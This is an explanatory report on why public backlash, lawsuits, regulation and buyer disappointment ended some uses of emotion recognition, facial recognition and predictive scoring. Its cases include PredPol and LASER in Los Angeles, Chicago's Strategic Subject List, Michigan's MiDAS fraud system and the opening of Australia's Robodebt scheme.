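# Why Some AI Application Markets Collapsed Under Public Backlash While Others Grew

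## Three markets and what counts as a collapse

Since the early 2010s, companies have sold governments, employers and schools software that makes judgements about people, such as whether a job applicant seems enthusiastic, whether a face in a crowd belongs to a wanted person, or whether a benefit claim is probably fraudulent. Three kinds of this software drew heavy public criticism at about the same time. Emotion recognition infers what a person feels from the face, voice or body. Facial recognition compares a face image with stored faces to find or confirm who someone is. Predictive scoring gives a person or place a number to forecast crime, fraud, performance or some other outcome. Some buyers gave up the software, some kept using it, and others stopped but later resumed. The reasons for these different outcomes bear on how the public may receive AI agents, which are AI systems that carry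 out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as sending email, buying goods or running software.

### How the systems work and whom they judge

| Kind of system | What goes in | What comes out | Typical buyer | Whom it judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Video or sound of a person, sometimes typing rhythm | A label or score for a feeling | Employers, call centres, schools | Applicants, staff, pupils, callers |
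| Live facial recognition | Video of passers-by and a watchlist | An alert that a face resembles one on the list | Police | Everyone who walks past |
| Retrospective facial recognition | An image from after an event and a store of photographs | A list of possible matches | Police | The person in the image and everyone in the store |
| Predictive scoring | Records of past crimes, claims, payments or grades | A number or rank | Police, courts, welfare agencies, schools, employers | Suspects, defendants, claimants, pupils, residents of an area |

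Sentiment analysis rates the emotional tone of speech or text, and vendors often sell it for scoring phone calls. It overlaps with emotion recognition when software analyses a voice. The European Union's AI Act, its general law on AI, separates the two by the data they use. The European Commission's *Article 3* limits emotion recognition to systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data that technical processing derives from a person's body or behaviour. Typing patterns count as biometric data, according to the law firm Freshfields. Written words do not, according to the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, and neither pain nor fatigue counts as an emotion. A call-centre product could therefore fall outside the legal definition by analysing a call's transcript instead of its sound, though the manager who bought it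 would still receive much the same score.

The government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes three ways British police use the technology. In live facial recognition, a camera films passers-by and software compares their faces with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. In retrospective facial recognition, an officer takes an image of a past event, for example from a shop or doorbell camera, and searches for the face among photographs of people police have arrested. Some officers also have an app that checks the identity of a person they have stopped. In all three, software converts each face into numbers, measures how similar two sets of numbers are, and returns a match when the similarity score passes a chosen threshold. A lower threshold finds more wanted people but also produces more false matches, which pair images of two different people, so an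 accuracy figure means little without the threshold used. A trained operator checks retrospective matches by eye, and an officer on the street decides what to do about a live alert.

Predictive scoring is the loosest of the three categories. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) uses a narrower one, in which machine learning predicts an individual's future outcome and somebody uses the prediction to make a decision about that individual. That definition leaves out software that forecasts where crime will happen, because the forecast concerns places. Predictive scoring includes it, along with the rest of predictive policing, where a score helps decide where police patrol or whom they watch. It also includes points systems that officials write by hand, if the total serves as a forecast. It excludes software that only applies eligibility rules to benefit claims,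 because that software forecasts nothing. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) covers both predictive scoring and eligibility software under a broader term, "automated decision systems", which help or replace human decision-making.

A score often measures something other than what its name suggests. For eight systems, Wang and colleagues list what each supposedly predicts and the proxy its developer could measure. COMPAS, a score for American defendants awaiting trial, supposedly predicts "pretrial risk", but its proxy is re-arrest within two years or failure to appear in court.

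The three kinds of software differ in how easily someone can show that they are wrong. An officer can often check a face match in minutes by looking at identity papers. A risk score can be checked only later, and the court's decision can affect the result. A defendant held in jail has no opportunity to miss a hearing, and a high bail amount can itself make reoffending more likely. For an emotion label, there may be no independent record to check against, only what the person says about it.

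The subject, the person a system judges, is often not the buyer. The 2022 review *AI-Based Emotion Recognition* describes employers who use the software to screen interview candidates and to monitor staff for fatigue, stress and happiness. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, lists examples such as call centres that track employees' anger and systems that monitor the attention of students or teachers. A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face uses a similar technique, but an owner who dislikes it can turn it off. A job applicant or a passer-by has no contract to cancel, so their complaint changes nothing until it reaches somebody who can act on it, perhaps the buyer's managers, a judge or a vendor worried about its reputation.

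### Retreat, collapse, displacement and pre-emptive ban

A retreat is a decision by a vendor, a buyer or a lawmaker to end a use of a system, and it can be as small as one contract. For example, suppose software computes an "honesty score" from a video call with someone who wants to rent a flat. If a letting agency buys the software and stops using it after tenants complain, that is a retreat, even if other agencies keep using it.

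A market for an AI use collapses when most of its vendors or buyers leave and the use does not return. For example, the market for honesty scores would have collapsed if nine of the ten agencies using them dropped them within two years, the vendors stopped selling them, and no agency had gone back five years later. It is hard to tell whether most buyers have left without knowing how many there were, and governments seldom publish that total. Redden and colleagues, who searched in 2020 for government systems that officials had paused or cancelled and found 61, warn that patterns are hard to establish with certainty when there are no public registers. Any verdict of collapse is also provisional because the use could still return, though the verdict is much better supported after six years than after six months.

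Displacement is easy to mistake for a plain retreat. The original use ends, but the buyer adopts another product for the same purpose. The letting agency, for example, stops scoring applicants' honesty from video and buys software that predicts missed rent from their bank statements. It still chooses tenants by a machine-generated score. Counting only cancelled contracts would make this look like a win for tenants.

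A pre-emptive ban forbids a use before anyone in the area has begun it, as when a city council outlaws honesty scores although no landlord in the city has bought one. Because no existing use ends, the ban is not a retreat and gives no evidence about whether buyers were satisfied. Redden and colleagues classified 18 of their 61 cases as pre-emptive bans and moratoriums, many of them involving facial recognition. They caution that police in some of those places may already have tried the technology through outside suppliers, in which case the ban would have ended a use and would count as a retreat.

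A vendor and a particular use of its product can fail independently. The honesty-score vendor could lose every letting agency and sell the same video analysis to insurers, perhaps at a better price. It could also go bankrupt while the use continued, because a rival bought the code and took over the contracts, or because the agencies kept running their copies. The European Commission defines a "withdrawal" as keeping a system from reaching the market, and a "recall" as taking it back from organisations that already have it, or disabling it. A vendor that only withdraws a product may leave many copies running.

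A use of AI that is suspended in one place can also survive in another. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, a study of why organisations abandon AI projects, mention that Uber suspended its vehicles in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. They searched a public database of AI incidents for responses such as "suspension" and "withdrawal" and found 143 cases, then discarded 52, some because the incident did not involve an AI system and others because the owner had only altered the system or had brought it back. A headline about a suspension is therefore weak evidence of a collapse until someone checks what happened next, and where.

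### Five drivers

A driver is a force that causes a retreat. Five of them come up again and again in arguments over these systems.

- Scientific critique: researchers publish evidence or arguments that a system cannot do what its vendor promises, or does it worse for some groups of people.
- Litigation: somebody sues, or credibly threatens to, and the vendor or buyer stops because of a judgment, a settlement or the cost of fighting.
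- Public opinion: protest, press coverage or voters' hostility makes the use embarrassing or politically expensive.
- Regulation: a legislature, city council or regulator forbids the use, or attaches conditions that the vendor or buyer will not meet.
- The buyer's own disappointment: the organisation that paid for the system finds that it does not help.

A lawsuit under an existing statute counts here as litigation, even though a law decides it, while a new city ordinance counts as regulation. Redden and colleagues combine the two in a "legal action" category of 19 cases, nine of which are city council votes to ban facial recognition or predictive policing. Counting all 19 as lawsuits would nearly double the true number.

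Disappointment is also different from lack of money. Chappidi and Singh sort the reasons for giving up an AI system into six overlapping groups. Two of these, resource constraints and organisational dynamics, include maintenance costs, missing expertise and weak support from senior managers. If a police force likes its software but cancels it because the budget fell, none of the five drivers explains the retreat. Some retreats will be of this kind, and forcing them into one of the five would be a mistake.

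Several drivers can work together. Redden and colleagues recorded every factor they could find behind each cancellation, and counted 147 across ten categories for 61 systems, or about 2.4 per system. Drivers also reinforce one another. Almost every case with a critical government review also had critical press coverage. In the letting agency example, a university tests the honesty score and finds it no better than guessing, a newspaper reports the study, a tenants' union sues, and the agency drops the product before the judge rules. There may be no answer to which of these events "really" caused the decision, but evidence can at least help show whether the agency would have dropped the product without the lawsuit.

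An organisation's stated reason for a decision may not be its real one. An agency that fears a lawsuit will prefer to cite its budget, since an admission of unfairness could be used in court, and a company whose product did not sell may prefer to cite principle. Critics faulted Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, for spreading misinformation, but Chappidi and Singh note that when Stanford withdrew it, the university's spokesperson publicly mentioned only the cost of maintaining it. Both the criticism and the cost may have contributed to the decision.

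A history of abandoned AI systems that relies on news reports will probably overstate public outrage and understate resource constraints. After discarding false leads, Chappidi and Singh found 91 abandoned systems in the incident database. Ethical concerns figured in 81 of them and resource constraints in four. They also surveyed practitioners, who described 17 projects that their organisations had abandoned or, in the practitioners' view, should have. Resource constraints figured in nine of these and ethical concerns in three. The comparison is imperfect because 17 is a small number and many of the surveyed projects were never put into use, whereas most of the database systems were already in use when their owners dropped them. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, a study of 40 campaigns against algorithms, also suspect unstated motives such as pressure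 from shareholders.

### Three tests of cause

Calling something the cause of a retreat should require more than showing that it was present at the time. It helps to check whether the supposed cause came first, whether documents from the time support it, and whether a similar buyer who was not exposed to it kept the system.

The timing test compares when decision-makers learned of a threat with when they decided to act, because announcement dates can mislead. A law can cause a retreat two years before it takes effect if the vendor has read the draft, and a company can announce a decision months after making it. A threat they learned of only after deciding cannot have caused the decision, so timing is the one test that can settle a question alone, though only by ruling a cause out. Passing it proves little, since nearly everything in a long public dispute happens before the end.

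Documents help rule out explanations. Board minutes, audits, contracts and emails from the months around the decision deserve more weight than interviews given years later, when everyone knows the outcome. Press releases also date from that time, but they were written for the public, with the incentives just described. Private companies rarely publish their minutes, so a lack of documents about poor sales, for example, is weak evidence that sales were good.

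Comparing similar buyers is the most informative test and the hardest to carry out. Suppose tenants sue one of two neighbouring letting agencies that have the same honesty score and the same sort of tenants. If that agency stops buying and its neighbour carries on, the lawsuit is more likely to be the cause. If both stop in the same month, a shared cause is more likely, perhaps a price rise. But the neighbour may have stopped out of fear after reading about the lawsuit, and then the test would wrongly rule the lawsuit out.

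Suitable comparisons are also scarce. Redden and colleagues built twelve detailed case studies, four each in policing, child welfare and fraud detection, to compare similar services in different countries. In all twelve, an agency stopped the system or decided not to pursue it. The cases can show what abandoned systems have in common, but not how they differ from systems that agencies kept. When nobody can find a comparable buyer that kept the system, the argument has to rely on dates and documents, and the conclusion should be weaker.

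## Police buy crime prediction and many drop it, 2011 to 2023

Predictive policing offers more chances than most uses of AI to compare similar buyers, because dozens of American police departments bought the same product, PredPol, and a few kept it after others had dropped it. Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed PredPol from a method for forecasting earthquake aftershocks. They released it in 2011, according to The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that later obtained millions of its forecasts. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Other police programmes scored people instead of places, including LASER, which Los Angeles police began using in 2011, and Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which dates from 2012.

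### How PredPol chose where to send officers

After an earthquake, another one nearby becomes more likely for a while. Burglaries cluster in a similar way, and in 2011 Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime*, applied the seismologists' method to burglaries in Los Angeles. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the version that officers used. It divides a city into squares 150 metres on a side and estimates a rate of crime for each:

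λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σᵢ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λₙ(t) is the expected rate of crime in square n at time t. The background rate, μₙ, is high if the square had a lot of crime over the past 365 days. The sum adds a boost for each earlier crime in the square, where tᵢ is the time of that crime, θ is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off, and ω is how quickly the effect fades.

Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. Immediately after a burglary the boost is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the rate triples to 0.03. A week later the boost has halved, and after a month it is about 0.001. The software estimates all three values from the crime records. It estimates which crimes were aftershocks of which, updates the values, and repeats until they settle.

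The software ranked the squares at four each morning. Commanders printed a map of the top 20 for each shift, with the nearest cross streets, and told officers to spend their free time there. Officers decided for themselves what to do when they arrived.

The forecasts changed little from day to day. In one Los Angeles division, 97% of the squares on a given day's map were also on the next day's, and 62% were still there thirty days later. An officer who knew the district could probably have named many of these squares.

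### Points for individuals

LASER stood for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration, and its designers compared it to a surgeon removing tumours. One part directed patrols to zones with a history of gun crime, and the other ranked people. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) gives the fullest account of how the ranking worked.

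Analysts at each police station gave a person five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, any earlier arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on their record. They added one point for each "quality police contact" in the previous two years. From 2017 they gave the violence and gun points for each arrest or incident in the past two years, so totals could go much higher. The 12 people with the most points in each area went on its list of "chronic offenders". Officers could receive a bulletin with the person's photograph, address and vehicles, and a warning that the bulletin did not justify a stop.

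In practice, police applied the rules for the list loosely. Two of the eight areas that inspectors visited did not use the points at all. The database listed 637 people, and 112 of them had a score of zero. Among the 255 people with detailed scores, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime. The police department told the inspectors that a "quality" contact meant one involving a gun, but no document defined the term.

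Chicago's list was far larger. *Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures* (Thomas, 2024) reports that it eventually covered more than 400,000 people and scored each from 0 to over 500 on how likely they were to commit a crime or be a victim of one, using factors such as earlier convictions. The Chicago Sun-Times obtained the database in 2017 and reported that 85% of those with the highest scores were Black men, some of them with no violent record.

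The effect of being on such a list depended on the police force. In Los Angeles, officers who went to check on listed people failed to find them about 70% of the time, and the inspectors could connect only one complaint and one use of force to the programme. In Pasco County, Florida, where the sheriff's office had its own list, the Tampa Bay Times found that deputies had made more than 12,500 checks and that at least one in ten of the people listed were minors.

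### When patrols create the records

Critics of predictive policing argued that crime records reflect where police have looked as well as where crime happens, so forecasts based on them would send officers back to the same neighbourhoods. In a hypothetical example, two districts, East and West, each have 100 drug offences a month. Police have watched East more closely, so they have recorded 60 offences there and 40 in West. Their one patrol finds and records 20 offences a month wherever it goes and deters nobody. If software sends the patrol to the district with more recorded offences, it goes to East every month, and nobody records offences in West. After five months, the records show 160 offences in East and 40 in West.

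The result depends on how the department assigns the patrol and which crimes it counts:

| Rule | East's records after five months | West's records after five months | East's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol goes where records are highest; police finds count | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Patrol time follows each district's share of records; police finds count | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Patrol goes where records are highest; only victims' reports count, 30 a month in each district | 210 | 190 | 52.5% |

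The error grows under the first rule, persists under the second and shrinks under the third. PredPol defended itself by saying it worked like the third. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told the broadcaster KQED for *Are California Police Departments Quietly Backing Away from Predictive Policing?* that the company never used arrest data, or data on crimes, such as drug offences, where an officer's bias could affect the record.

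This answers the simplest version of the argument well, but some customers did not follow the company's advice. PredPol made nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions for Piscataway, New Jersey. MacDonald responded that the company told police to leave out such offences and that police made their own decisions. Victims' reports are also an imperfect guide to where crime happens. If East and West each have 100 crimes, and victims report 40 in East and 30 in West, the patrol will keep going to East even without a growing feedback loop.

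The best-known test of the loop was a 2016 simulation in which the researchers Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have concentrated on Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. PredPol advised against forecasting drug crime, so the result shows what the algorithm does with skewed records but is weaker evidence about typical use.

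The Markup obtained real forecasts that the company had left on an unprotected server. Its 2021 analysis with the news site Gizmodo covered 5.9 million predictions for 38 cities and counties. Reporters counted the predictions in each census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people. In 32 of the 38 places, the most-targeted 5% of block groups had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the place as a whole. They had a higher proportion of low-income households in 27 places, and of White residents in only eight.

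The reporters could not check whether crimes had happened where the software predicted them, so the pattern could come from biased records, more crime in poor neighbourhoods, or both. MacDonald said that residents of the targeted areas reported more crimes. He also called the data erroneous, partly because it included forecasts for departments that had stopped using the software, but the reporters had already removed those. In the 11 places that supplied arrest records, arrests in forecast areas were about as frequent on days without a prediction as on days with one. Few officers may have been acting on the forecasts, in which case the software had less effect, good or bad, than critics feared or the company promised.

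### Evidence that it reduced crime

The main evidence in PredPol's favour comes from a 2015 paper by Mohler and colleagues. On 510 test days across three Los Angeles divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, a crime analyst and the algorithm each drew a map, and a random draw decided which one officers received. Neither officers nor commanders knew which method had produced it. In one of the Los Angeles divisions, the researchers also tested forecasts that officers had not seen. The algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, compared with 2.1% for the analyst's boxes and about 1% for boxes placed at random.

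The paper's better-known result, a 7.4% reduction in crime, is much weaker. It comes from a regression of each day's crimes on the minutes officers spent in the boxes, and it compares average patrol time with none, not the algorithm's days with the analyst's. The estimate for the analyst's boxes was about half as large and not statistically significant. But the gap between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error, so the trial does not establish that the algorithm's patrols prevented more crime than the analyst's.

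The trial also did not randomise patrol time. On a day with a lot of crime, officers have more calls to answer and less time to patrol the boxes, which would make patrols look effective even if they did nothing. In the Foothill division, where each method had 62 days, there were 346 crimes on the algorithm's days and 347 on the analyst's. An advantage of a few per cent could easily go undetected in counts that small. The paper disclosed that five of its seven authors were founders or board members of PredPol. The other two worked for the participating police forces.

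A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, evaluated independently by the research institute RAND, found no statistical evidence that forecasts reduced crime more than ordinary maps of recent crime. The police there built their own forecasting model in 2012, and three districts used its maps to plan special operations against property crime while three others used the ordinary maps. But six districts are too few to detect a modest effect, and commanders skipped the monthly meetings where they were supposed to agree on tactics. In the forecasting districts under one command, which was working much harder than the other, property crime fell by 35% relative to the comparison districts in the first four months, but the fall did not last. Ratcliffe (2020), who ran a later randomised trial in Philadelphia, stressed how hard it is to estimate and prevent crime in small areas.

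The evidence from routine use in Los Angeles was even weaker. The company that helped design LASER credited it with cutting killings in one area from 36 to 16 in a year, but the Office of the Inspector General knew of no study of later years or other areas. Between 2017 and 2018, violent crime fell by 5% inside LASER zones and by 4% outside them. Up to a third of the police time recorded in the zones came from cars parked at police buildings there.

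PredPol's records were also poor. For 2018, one tracking system showed that officers in the Harbor area had spent 9 hours in PredPol's prediction boxes, and another showed 373. In January 2019, 74% of visits to the boxes lasted less than a minute, whereas the average stop in the company's own trial had lasted 20 minutes. These visit lengths were recorded by different methods, but visits were clearly shorter in routine use than in the trial. The inspectors concluded that they could not tell whether either programme reduced crime.

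*Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, published by The Markup in October 2023, compared 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes reported there in 2018. Fewer than 100 forecasts, under 0.5%, matched a crime of the right type during the right shift. This is the share of forecasts that matched a crime, whereas the 4.7% in Los Angeles is the share of crimes that fell in a forecast box. The Los Angeles algorithm drew 40 boxes a day for 117 days, and 46 crimes fell inside those 4,680 boxes, a rate of about 1%. The analyst's rate was about 0.4%. Plainfield's rate was therefore perhaps half that of the founders' own trial in Los Angeles. Plainfield is a smaller city, where the software made about 80 forecasts a day and people never reported more than 22 crimes in a day.

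Buyers could still fairly complain about the low rate, since an officer would have had to visit more than 200 boxes to find one with a matching crime. It is also unclear from Plainfield whether patrols would have deterred anyone, because officers there visited only 129 of the forecast locations, and officials said even those visits were coincidental.

### Who stopped, and when

NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the American association of criminal defence lawyers, includes a list of police departments that ended or suspended such programmes. Together with inspectors' reports and news coverage, it gives this order of events:

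| Place | What ended | Date | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Cruz, California | PredPol | 2017; city ban on 23 June 2020 | It set officers against communities |
| Hagerstown, Maryland | Forecasting service costing $15,000 a year | 2018 | A study found skewed data and little effect |
| Los Angeles | LASER's list of individuals | Suspended August 2018; ended 5 April 2019 | No results |
| Chicago | Strategic Subject List | 2019 | Doubts about whether it worked |
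| Los Angeles | PredPol | 15 April 2020 | Pandemic budget |
| Pittsburgh | Predictive policing programme | June 2020 | Concern about racial bias |

Santa Cruz police stopped using crime forecasts when Andy Mills became chief, three years before the city banned them. When the council voted, Mills gave the reason shown in the table and supported a ban until science had proved the technology. Mayor Justin Cummings, who proposed the ban, argued that biased policing would produce biased forecasts. The ban made it harder for a later chief to resume forecasting.

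In Los Angeles, the order of events suggests that protest was the first cause. On 24 July 2018 the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group, and the American Civil Liberties Union spoke about the programmes at a special meeting of the police commissioners, the civilian board that oversees the department. The department then told its areas to stop adding people to the LASER database. The commissioners ordered the inspector general's review later, on 14 August, so it cannot have caused the suspension.

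It probably did help make the suspension permanent. The department had been planning a revised list, but on 5 April 2019, a few weeks after the review came out, police chief Michel Moore told the commissioners in a memo that officers would no longer use the bulletins. Moore also wrote that the department would not use programmes that fail to produce results, as Audacy reported in *LAPD to End of Controversial Data Collection Program*.

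The LAPD kept using PredPol for another year, though it faced the same protesters and an equally inconclusive review. At the commissioners' meeting on 9 April 2019, covered by Courthouse News in *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*, one commissioner asked why the department could not pause its location forecasts while it revised them. Moore replied that giving up PredPol would put officers at a disadvantage. UCLA graduate students asked the commissioners to reject the research behind PredPol because one of its authors had co-founded the company. PredPol may have lasted longer than LASER because it marked squares on a map, whereas LASER listed people, who could complain about being on the list.

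Moore ended PredPol in a memo dated 15 April 2020. According to BuzzFeed News, he blamed the pandemic's effect on the city's finances and denied that activists' concerns were the reason. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) quotes him on projected costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The inspector general had reported a year earlier that the company was providing the software free, so the saving was presumably on a future contract. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who has written a book on data-driven policing, told KQED that it was an easy decision after years of public pressure. The two explanations are compatible, because a police chief who has to cut spending is likely to start with a program that few people defend.

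There is less evidence for Chicago and Pittsburgh. Thomas writes that Chicago dropped its list after the city's inspector general raised concerns about efficacy, but gives only the year, which is too vague to test the timing. Pittsburgh suspended its programme during the national protests after the police killing of George Floyd on 25 May 2020, and both the timing and the stated reason suggest public pressure.

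### Lack of benefit against protest

Protest does not explain the smaller buyers' exits well, though accounts of police dropping crime prediction mostly credit it. Milpitas, California, left one year into a three-year contract worth $37,000 because the benefit was too small for the price. Mountain View spent more than $60,000 over five years and called the results mixed. Palo Alto's police said they got no value from the software, and those of Rio Rancho, New Mexico, said they learned nothing new from it. The reasons NACDL lists for these four departments do not include protest or bias.

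The Markup got similar answers in 2021. Of the 13 departments that replied to its questions, 11 had stopped using the software. Piscataway's police chief called it "a useless tool". A sergeant in West Springfield, Massachusetts, saw no need to pay for "a system to tell us what we already knew", a complaint to be expected when the map barely changes from day to day. Only officials in Elgin, Illinois, expressed concern about the racial and income disparities.

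These stated reasons may not be the real ones, but the dates are stronger evidence. To select its forecasts, The Markup established when each of its 38 departments had used PredPol, and for 20 of them the forecasts end before January 2021. Fourteen of those 20 end before George Floyd's death, nine of them in 2018 or 2019. The protests of 2020 cannot have caused those 14 exits, although local campaigns could have contributed to some of them, as they did in Los Angeles. A department may also have lost interest long before its end date, which may only be when its contract expired.

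A few buyers were satisfied. Police in Decatur, Georgia, were still using PredPol in 2021 and said that it helped them decide where to patrol. They arrested Black people at nine times the rate of White people. In under three years, PredPol made more than 11,000 predictions for each of two block groups that together held a third of the city's low-income households. Decatur's continued use of the software suggests that evidence of unequal treatment was not enough by itself to end a contract.

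For most of the smaller departments, then, disappointment better explains why they dropped crime prediction. Protest mattered more in Los Angeles and Pittsburgh, and in Los Angeles it worked partly by forcing an inspection that exposed how little the department knew about its own results. PredPol may have prevented some crime where officers used it seriously, but hardly any department both used it that way and kept good enough records to find out. By 2020 MacDonald was telling KQED that prediction was only a small part of what the company did, and that its main purpose was to make patrols more transparent.

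### The sale to SoundThinking

In 2022 Geolitica offered the police of San Ramon, California, three levels of service. The city bought the cheapest, and only the most expensive included automatic guidance on where to patrol. In autumn 2023 Wired reported that the company would close at the end of the year. SoundThinking, which sells the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began buying some of its intellectual property and moving Geolitica's customers to Resource Router, SoundThinking's own system for directing patrols. Sam Klepper, a SoundThinking vice-president, told The Markup that the purchase included none of the crime prediction technology or code.

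That ended PredPol's forecasts, but the customers who moved across still used software to help decide where to send officers, so for them it was closer to a change of product than a collapse. SoundThinking had also bought another predictive policing company, HunchLab, in 2018. At the time of the sale, both companies advertised that their patrol systems could use elements of risk terrain modelling, a Rutgers University method that identifies features of a place, such as vacant lots, associated with crime. The method can also guide responses other than patrols. In Newark, New Jersey, a housing organisation used it to choose vacant lots for new homes. European police can still buy forecasts about places, because the EU's AI Act bans some predictions based on a person's characteristics or personality but, as Thomas notes, leaves out the geographic systems that many European forces use.

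## Courts and protests stop scoring in welfare and schools, 2013 to 2020

A police department that found crime forecasts useless could let the contract lapse. Welfare agencies had less reason to give up a faulty system, because wrongful findings of fraud or debt brought in money. Michigan's unemployment agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud between 2013 and 2015, most of them wrongly. People who later sued said the agency's contingency fund had grown by about $152 million by October 2016.

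The Michigan system and a similar one in Australia estimated people's past earnings, so they fit the definition of predictive scoring only loosely. But they worked much like risk scores, because officials acted on a statistical guess about a person and left that person to disprove it.

### Averaged wages in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) produced fraud findings with little or no human review. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a suit by people accused of fraud, describes how the system worked according to their complaint. When an employer reported a worker's pay for a quarter, the software spread it evenly over the weeks. Someone who had worked only the first six weeks and honestly claimed benefits for the other seven would therefore seem to have hidden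 wages in all seven.

The software then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. One question was whether they had intentionally given false information to get benefits, but the questionnaire did not explain why the person was under suspicion. Failing to answer within ten days led to an automatic finding of fraud. The state demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times the amount, so a person who had received $3,000 would owe $15,000.

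The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that a full review reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 it had passed to an investigator. A human check therefore reduced the errors but left many. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The earlier and better-known error rate of 93%, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), also concerns false findings of fraud and does not mean that 93% of the accused owed nothing.

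Averaging wages over a quarter was the largest source of error in a batch of cases that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed earlier in 2017. It was involved in 72% of the reversals, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

The cause of the retreat is less clear than its date. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a later ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the judge wrote that the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, ordered the automatic findings switched off around August 2015 because staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. The US Department of Labor warned her in writing that a computer may not make such findings, but its letter is dated 4 September, and its formal report followed in November. Claimants had filed a federal lawsuit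 in April 2015, early enough to have influenced her. She was a defendant in *Cahoo*, which gave her a reason to credit her staff's warnings instead of the lawsuit. The April suit was settled in February 2017, and the settlement mostly made binding what the agency was already doing, as the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency acknowledged in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

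Compensation took much longer. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people could claim damages from the state for violations of due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) dates final approval of a $20 million settlement to 29 January 2024, more than eight years after the switch-off. Meanwhile the agency kept MiDAS but had staff make the fraud decisions.

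### Robodebt

Australia made the same mistake with annual income. Since 2001, Centrelink, the Australian benefits service, had compared the income claimants reported with tax records. When the two did not match and the claimant could not explain why, staff asked the employer or bank for the earnings in each fortnight. Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020) explains that the new scheme, which the public came to call Robodebt, dropped that step. Centrelink averaged the income in the tax records over the period of employment and assumed the person had earned that amount each fortnight. Anyone who disagreed had to find old payslips or bank statements. Potential debts rose from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week.

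For example, a shop assistant earns A$1,500 a fortnight from July to December, loses her job, and claims unemployment benefit from January to June. She correctly reports no income and receives the full A$559 a fortnight. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$19,500 and gives the whole tax year as her period of employment. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$750 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. In late 2019, according to Services Australia, the benefits agency, and YourLifeChoices, a website for older Australians, the first A$104 of fortnightly income did not affect the benefit. The next A$150 reduced it by 50 cents in the dollar, and anything above that by 60 cents. The alleged overpayment in each fortnight is therefore:

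(150 × 0.50) + (496 × 0.60) = 75 + 297.60 = A$372.60

Over 13 fortnights this comes to A$4,843.80, although she owes nothing. Centrelink often added a 10% penalty. The debt arises because the employer gave the wrong dates of work, on a form she may never have seen. With the correct dates, the average would have been right.

Few claimants had the steady income that the method assumed. An expert witness for a later public inquiry pointed out in The Conversation that students were especially exposed to errors because the Australian tax year starts in July and does not match the academic year.

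One of these students was Deanna Amato, who worked full-time at a café, then part-time after starting a course. The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) shows that Centrelink averaged her A$24,811 in earnings for the year to A$949.05 a fortnight and used that figure to claim she owed A$2,924.28. Centrelink wrote to an address she had left years earlier, then took her A$1,709.87 tax refund. After she sued, officials obtained her payslips and found that she had been overpaid by A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid by about A$487 in two others.

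Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes 2014 advice within the Department of Social Services that averaging might not comply with benefits law. The commission found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the department that ran Centrelink, intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet. Public criticism was intense by the end of 2016, and the government paused the scheme in January 2017. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. The commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It referred neither official for prosecution because key admissions could not be used in a criminal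 trial.

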